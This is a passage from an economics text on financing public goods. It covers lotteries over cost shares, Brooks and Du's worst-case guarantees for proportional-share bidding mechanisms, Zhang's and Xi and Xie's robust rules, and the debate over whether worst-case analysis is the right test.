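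The running example shows how far the second best can be from exact balance. With w = 0.5, the project costs 1.5, and the two agents together pay 2.2 − 0.5·(s_1 + s_2) when it goes ahead. They pay 1.65 at the threshold and exactly 1.5 when the signals add up to 1.4. When both signals are 1 and the project is most valuable, they pay only 1.2, so the council needs reserves to cover the remaining 0.3.

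A lottery can also make agents lose money if they pay before the draw and the project doesn't go ahead. The designer can avoid this by collecting only when the project goes ahead and raising the charge to keep the expected payment the same. In the high/low example, a high agent who faces a low one pays 1 with probability 0.82, instead of 0.82 for certain.

Agents must also trust the council to abide by the draw. When only one signal is high, the project is worth 1.5 and costs 1.4, so if the draw is against building, the council and the agents could all gain by agreeing to build anyway. But if high agents expect such an agreement, claiming to be low becomes more attractive and the extra revenue disappears. The council must therefore commit to abandoning some worthwhile projects, and a public draw by an outsider would make that commitment more believable.

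A council that cannot make such a commitment loses little in this example. Under the best affordable rule without a lottery, the council builds whenever agent 1's signal is high. This rule yields 0.650 instead of 0.656, but it gives agent 2 no say in the decision.

The designer needs the joint distribution of signals to choose the score, the thresholds and p, but the agents do not need it to decide what to report. The designer's mistakes about the distribution are therefore less harmful than under belief-based fees. Suppose the council sets p = 0.82 because it thinks the signals match with probability 0.8, when the true probability is 0.9. Every agent still reports truthfully and nobody loses by taking part, but the council runs an average deficit of about 0.01.

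## Guarantees when the designer does not know what people know

The two-threshold policy keeps reports truthful even if the council is wrong about how likely each signal is, but not if it is wrong about how signals determine values. Suppose the council in the running example believes that w = 0.5, so it charges agent 1 the pivotal price of 0.7 when agent 2 reports 0.6. If w is really 0, an agent 1 with signal 0.65 values the project at only 0.65 and does better by reporting a signal low enough to stop the project.

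Brooks and Du (2024), in *On the Structure of Informationally Robust Optimal Mechanisms*, raise this objection to ex post incentive compatibility in general: the designer still has to know which signals are possible and how they affect everyone's preferences. They instead rank mechanisms by their guarantees. A mechanism's guarantee is the lowest expected surplus it yields in any equilibrium, under any information structure consistent with the few facts the designer knows. The agents share a common prior and play an equilibrium, but the designer need not know the prior or choose the equilibrium.

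Brooks and Du also define the potential of an information structure as the highest expected surplus that any mechanism can achieve in any equilibrium under that structure. A mechanism's guarantee can't exceed the potential of any structure, because under each structure the mechanism achieves at least its guarantee and at most that structure's potential. So if a mechanism's guarantee equals the potential of some structure, no other mechanism has a higher guarantee.

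### Bids and proportional shares

Brooks and Du apply this approach to public goods in *Robust Mechanisms for the Financing of Public Goods*. The group can spend any amount between 0 and 1, and each unit of spending is worth v_i to agent i. The designer knows that the values always add up to at least V, which is more than 1, so full spending is efficient, and everybody knows it. The designer does not know who benefits or what each agent knows. Signals may be correlated and values interdependent in any way.

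The designer has no list of signals for agents to report, so each agent submits a bid b_i of zero or more. If the bids add up to x, the group spends Q(x), which rises with x at a decreasing rate until it reaches 1. Agent i pays b_i/x of this amount. Payments therefore always equal the cost, and an agent who bids zero pays nothing, whatever the others do. Brooks and Du call a mechanism "participation secure" if it has such a safe action.

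A climate treaty illustrates the idea. Suppose China and the United States divide a planned cut in emissions into two equal tiers, the first with 40 shares and the second with 60. If China asks for 30 shares and the United States for 40, they fill the first tier and half of the second. They must therefore make three quarters of the planned cut, with China responsible for 3/7 of that amount and the United States for 4/7. A country that asks for one share fewer lowers its own burden but also reduces the total cut, and it reduces the total by more when the first tier is not yet full.

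### Deriving the guarantee

Whatever agents know, each of them could raise all their bids by a tiny amount. In equilibrium, the average effect of this change on the agent's own payoff is zero or negative. Adding these effects for all agents to the surplus therefore gives a lower bound on the true surplus.

Agent i's payoff is v_i·Q(x) − (b_i/x)·Q(x). When the values add up to exactly V, the surplus plus the n marginal effects is

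(V − 1)·(Q(x) + Q′(x)) − (n − 1)·Q(x)/x.

This expression depends on the total bid but not on who bid what or who benefits, because the shares are proportional. With two agents and spending that depends only on the total bid, only proportional shares have this property and also charge nothing to an agent who bids zero.

The average of the expression over equilibrium bids is a lower bound on expected surplus. Since the designer cannot predict the bids, the best schedule gives the expression the same value λ at every total until spending reaches 1:

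(V − 1)·(Q(x) + Q′(x)) − (n − 1)·Q(x)/x = λ, with Q(0) = 0.

The solution is

Q(x) = λ/(V − 1) · ∫₀ˣ e^(y − x)·(x/y)^a dy, where a = (n − 1)/(V − 1).

A higher λ scales up the schedule, so spending reaches 1 at a lower total, x̄. Beyond x̄, spending stays at 1 and the expression becomes V − 1 − (n − 1)/x, which is lowest at x̄. The designer should therefore raise λ until λ equals V − 1 − (n − 1)/x̄.

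For two agents and V = 3, the equation is 2(Q + Q′) − Q/x = λ. Solving it numerically gives x̄ ≈ 2.256 and λ ≈ 1.557, so the mechanism guarantees about 1.56 of an efficient surplus of 2, or 78 per cent. If spending rose linearly, with Q(x) = x up to 1, the left-hand side would be 1 + 2x below the cap. It would rise from 1 to 3, so the same argument would guarantee only 1. Compared with the linear schedule, the concave one gives agents more reason to raise their bids when spending is low and less when it is high.

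| Total of the two bids | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.996 | 1 |

Suppose agent 1 bids 0.75 and agent 2 bids 0.25. The group spends 0.84, of which agent 1 pays 0.63. If agent 1 cut its bid to 0.25, the group would spend 0.56 and agent 1 would pay 0.28. This would lower agent 1's payoff from 1.05 to 0.85 if it values each unit at 2, but raise it from 0.21 to 0.28 if it values each unit at 1. So only agents with less to gain from the project still free ride.

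The surplus can be as low as the guaranteed 1.56 even in a very easy case. If both agents know that each values a unit at 1.5, both bid about 0.43 in equilibrium. They spend 0.78 and their surplus is 1.56, while an agreement to split the cost equally would have given them 2. If they know that agent 1's value is 3 and agent 2's is 0, agent 1 bids 2.26 and pays for everything, and the surplus is 2. Equal cost shares would fail here because agent 2 would refuse.

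Underestimating the project's value does little harm. Brooks and Du show that the average surplus lost is at most (n − 1)/x̄, however far the true sum of values exceeds V. In the example this bound is 0.44, so if the values add up to 5, the same schedule yields an average surplus of at least 3.56, compared with the efficient surplus of 4.

### Reading spending as a probability

The same formulas hold for a yes-or-no project with a cost of 1 if Q(x) is the probability of building rather than the amount provided, because risk-neutral agents care only about averages. Brooks and Du make this substitution only for a sale between a buyer and a seller, so applying it to a public project goes beyond their paper. Agent i would pay b_i/x if the project goes ahead and nothing otherwise, so the payments would still equal the cost whether or not the project is built.

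As with the lottery in the two-threshold policy, the council would have to commit to the draw. When both agents value the project at 1.5, the council would abandon it 22 per cent of the time, even though everybody knows it is worth three times its cost.

### The information structure that makes the task hardest

To show that no mechanism can guarantee more, Brooks and Du construct an information structure whose potential is as close to λ as we like. The values always add up to V, and each agent's value is proportional to their signal:

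v_i = V·s_i/(s_1 + … + s_n).

The probability density of a signal profile depends only on the sum of the signals. For two agents and V = 3, the sum lies between 0 and 2.256 with density proportional to e^x/√x, and every split of a given sum is equally likely. The exact construction excludes signals very close to zero and then lets the excluded range shrink. At signals (0.6, 0.2), the project is worth 2.25 to agent 1 and 0.75 to agent 2. But agent 2 sees only 0.2, so agent 2 cannot tell whether the project is worth 1.5 to them, as it would be if the other signal were also 0.2, or 0.3, as it would be if the other signal were 1.8.

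If ρ(x) is the density at a profile whose signals add up to x, spending there contributes

(V − 1)·(ρ(x) − ρ′(x)) − (n − 1)·V·ρ(x)/x

per unit to the most that any mechanism can achieve, after subtracting the rents it creates for agents with slightly higher signals. Brooks and Du choose ρ so that this is zero at every sum below x̄. Only profiles at the very top contribute anything, because nobody there has a higher signal from which to imitate them. The potential is then V − 1 times the density of the sum at x̄, which is 2 · 0.778 = 1.557 in the example. If agents in this structure face the proportional mechanism, it is an equilibrium for each to bid exactly their signal.

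The worst-case structures are among the exceptions to Kosenok and Severinov's positive result for three or more agents, so this result does not conflict with theirs. Because the density depends only on the sum, a slight understatement by one agent changes the pattern of reports in the same way as a slight understatement by another. The designer therefore can't tell whom to fine and whom to pay.

### The dividing line

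The integral for Q(x) is finite only if a is less than 1, which requires V to exceed n. Brooks and Du prove that a positive guarantee is possible exactly when this condition holds, that is, when the project is certain to be worth more than its whole cost to the average agent. With two agents, the best guarantees are as follows.

| Lowest possible sum of values, V | Efficient surplus, V − 1 | Best guarantee |
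|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.72 |

When V is n or less, the density of the sum can grow without bound near zero, leaving almost no probability on the high sums that produce the surplus. Suppose two agents' values always add up to 1.5, each signal is at least 0.005, and the sum of the signals is at most 1. Brooks and Du's bound then limits the surplus to about 0.025, while the efficient surplus is 0.5. If the lowest signal is 0.0005, the limit is about 0.003. These limits hold for every exactly balanced mechanism that satisfies interim participation, even if the designer knows the information structure and can choose the equilibrium. Mailath and Postlewaite found a similar collapse with private values, but only as the group grew large.

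The condition is less severe if the designer knows a minimum value for each agent. Suppose a project costs c, is worth at least V in total, and is worth at least m to each agent. The designer can charge everybody m per unit without driving anyone away, which leaves a shortfall of c − n·m and an uncertain value of V − n·m. The condition for a positive guarantee becomes

(V − n·m)/(c − n·m) > n.

With two agents, c = 1 and V = 1.5, no guarantee is possible if m = 0. If each agent is sure to value the project at 0.375 or more (m = 0.375), the ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the earlier calculation applies to the remaining quarter of the cost. The guarantee is then 0.25 · 1.557 = 0.39 out of an efficient surplus of 0.5. Once m reaches 0.5, fixed equal shares cover the whole cost.

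In a large group, however, these minimum values must add up to nearly the full cost of the project. If 100 residents consider a project that costs 1 per head and is worth at least 2 per head, the guarantee is positive only if each of them values it at about 0.99 or more.

The project need not always be worth building. Suppose the designer knows only that the sum of two agents' values lies between 0 and 3 and averages at least 2.5. Brooks and Du show that the schedule for V = 3 is still the best and guarantees half of 1.557, or 0.78. In general, the average sum must exceed n. In the worst case for this example, a public announcement reveals whether the sum is 2 or 3, and the surplus almost disappears when the sum is 2.

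### If people know their own values

When values are private, there is no uncertainty about what each signal means, so the designer can ask agents for their values and make truthful reporting a dominant strategy. In *Robust Private Supply of a Public Good*, Zhang (2022) studies a private-values setting in which the seller knows each agent's average value but not the distribution around it or the correlation between agents. The good costs nothing to provide, no agent may ever lose by taking part, and the seller maximises the lowest possible expected revenue.

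Suppose two agents have values between 0 and 1 that average 0.84 each. Zhang's optimal rule provides the good with probability

(v_1 + v_2 − 1.2)/0.8

when this is positive, and never otherwise. The envelope formula then gives total payments of 1.5·(v_1 + v_2 − 1.2). Because this is a straight line in the sum of the values, its average depends only on the two known averages, whatever the correlation. The seller therefore expects at least 1.5 · (1.68 − 1.2) = 0.72. Cases in which the values add up to less than 1.2 can only help, since the seller then collects zero instead of a negative amount.

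This rule is also one of the lotteries over fixed shares from the benchmark. The seller draws a price for agent 1 uniformly between 0.2 and 1, charges agent 2 the remainder of 1.2, and provides the good if both accept. The payments would therefore exactly cover a project costing 1.2, although Zhang does not consider costs. The guarantee is only 43 per cent of the agents' average total value of 1.68. In the worst case, both agents value the good at 1 with probability 0.36, and the seller gains nothing on balance from providing it at any other pair of values. If the agents' average values are far enough apart, Zhang's best rule ignores the agent with the lower average.

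The problem is easier in a large group if values are independent and the cost per head is tiny. Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*, propose building when the sum of the values reaches a threshold slightly below its expected level, with pivotal payments. The designer needs to know only the average values, whereas Güth and Hellwig's second best requires the full distributions. As the group grows, this rule covers its expected cost and achieves almost all of the first-best surplus, provided that the cost grows more slowly than √n, the limit on receipts described earlier.

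Suppose 10,000 residents value a lighthouse at amounts drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Their total value has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of about 29. If residents may refuse to take part, no mechanism can collect more than about 23 on average. If the lighthouse costs 5, the town can build it only when the total is at least 4,950. It then builds with probability 0.96 and collects about 5.1 on average, which covers the expected cost of 4.8.

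The rule works for many distributions because a resident with a higher value tends to have a higher virtual value too. Xi and Xie show that the covariance between the two is always half the average squared value, even when virtual values sometimes fall as values rise. The town can therefore use values in place of the virtual values it cannot calculate.

Independence and an accurate average are essential, though. If the true average value in the example were 0.49 instead of 0.5, with the same spread, the town would build only about 4 per cent of the time. At 0.51 it would nearly always build but collect almost nothing, because hardly anyone would be pivotal. A common shock such as a recession could easily move the average by that much. Xi and Xie's rule protects a designer who does not know the shape of the distribution, while Zhang's protects one who does not know how values move together.

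### Is the worst case the right test?

In *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, Brooks and Du (2025) defend worst-case analysis as a way to find good models. They recall that in the late 1970s Roger Myerson used a small computing budget to solve three simple auction examples. Private information did not reduce the seller's revenue in the first two, where values were correlated, but it did in the third, where they were independent. Myerson built the theory of optimal auctions on that harder case, while the correlated cases led to the fragile bets discussed earlier.

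A designer could build one huge mechanism that contains a suitable set of bets for each information structure, but Brooks and Du doubt that people could play it as intended. They argue that designing for the worst case tends to produce something simpler. They prove that a designer who seeks the best guarantee loses nothing by considering only mechanisms whose actions form an ordered list, and by checking only whether agents would move to the next action on it. The proportional mechanism has this form, since its guarantee relies only on small increases in bids.

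These results do not show that a council should care only about the worst case. In the 2026 lecture *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, which has the same title as the 2025 survey, Brooks says that the worst-case criterion has been productive but that economists are still struggling to justify it. The survey compares a mechanism that always yields 1 with another that yields 2 in every situation except one, where it yields nothing. The criterion selects the first, even if the exceptional situation is wildly implausible. Similarly, the two agents who each value the project at 1.5 lose 0.44 of surplus because the mechanism protects them against confusion they do not have.

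One remedy is to exclude implausible information structures. A council might assume that residents know at least their own values. Brooks and Du report that the theory for such minimum levels of knowledge is at an early stage and has not yet explained why independent private values should be a natural benchmark.

They also consider participation security too strong. Suppose a project costs 1 and has the same value to each of two agents: 0.9 with probability 0.99, and 0 otherwise. An agent who takes the safe action pays nothing, so the other would have to pay the whole cost of 1 for something worth at most 0.9 to them. Both agents refusing to contribute is therefore an equilibrium in every participation-secure mechanism, and the guarantee is zero. Yet whatever the agents know, a designer who also knew it could secure nearly all of the available surplus of about 0.8 by building whenever the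 project's expected value to each agent is at least 0.5 and charging each of them half the cost.

The criterion is of little use to a council that can compel people to pay. The worst case for such a council is that nobody knows anything, and its best response is to decide using average values without asking anyone. Brooks and Du accept that governments often have such powers and that participation constraints matter less for them. The proportional mechanism is better suited to a treaty among a few countries, each of which can refuse to sign and stands to gain a great deal if the others join.

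Even there, the countries would have to find an equilibrium. For two agents, Brooks and Du also simulate the straight-line schedule, under which people pledge amounts and scale them down if the total exceeds the cost. Its guarantee is close to the best possible when the designer knows the average sum of values, but falls well short when the designer knows only a moderate minimum. Brooks and Du still regard it as a good candidate for practical use. It is easier to explain than a schedule that solves a differential equation, but economists have no settled theory of how complicated a mechanism can be before people stop playing it as predicted.
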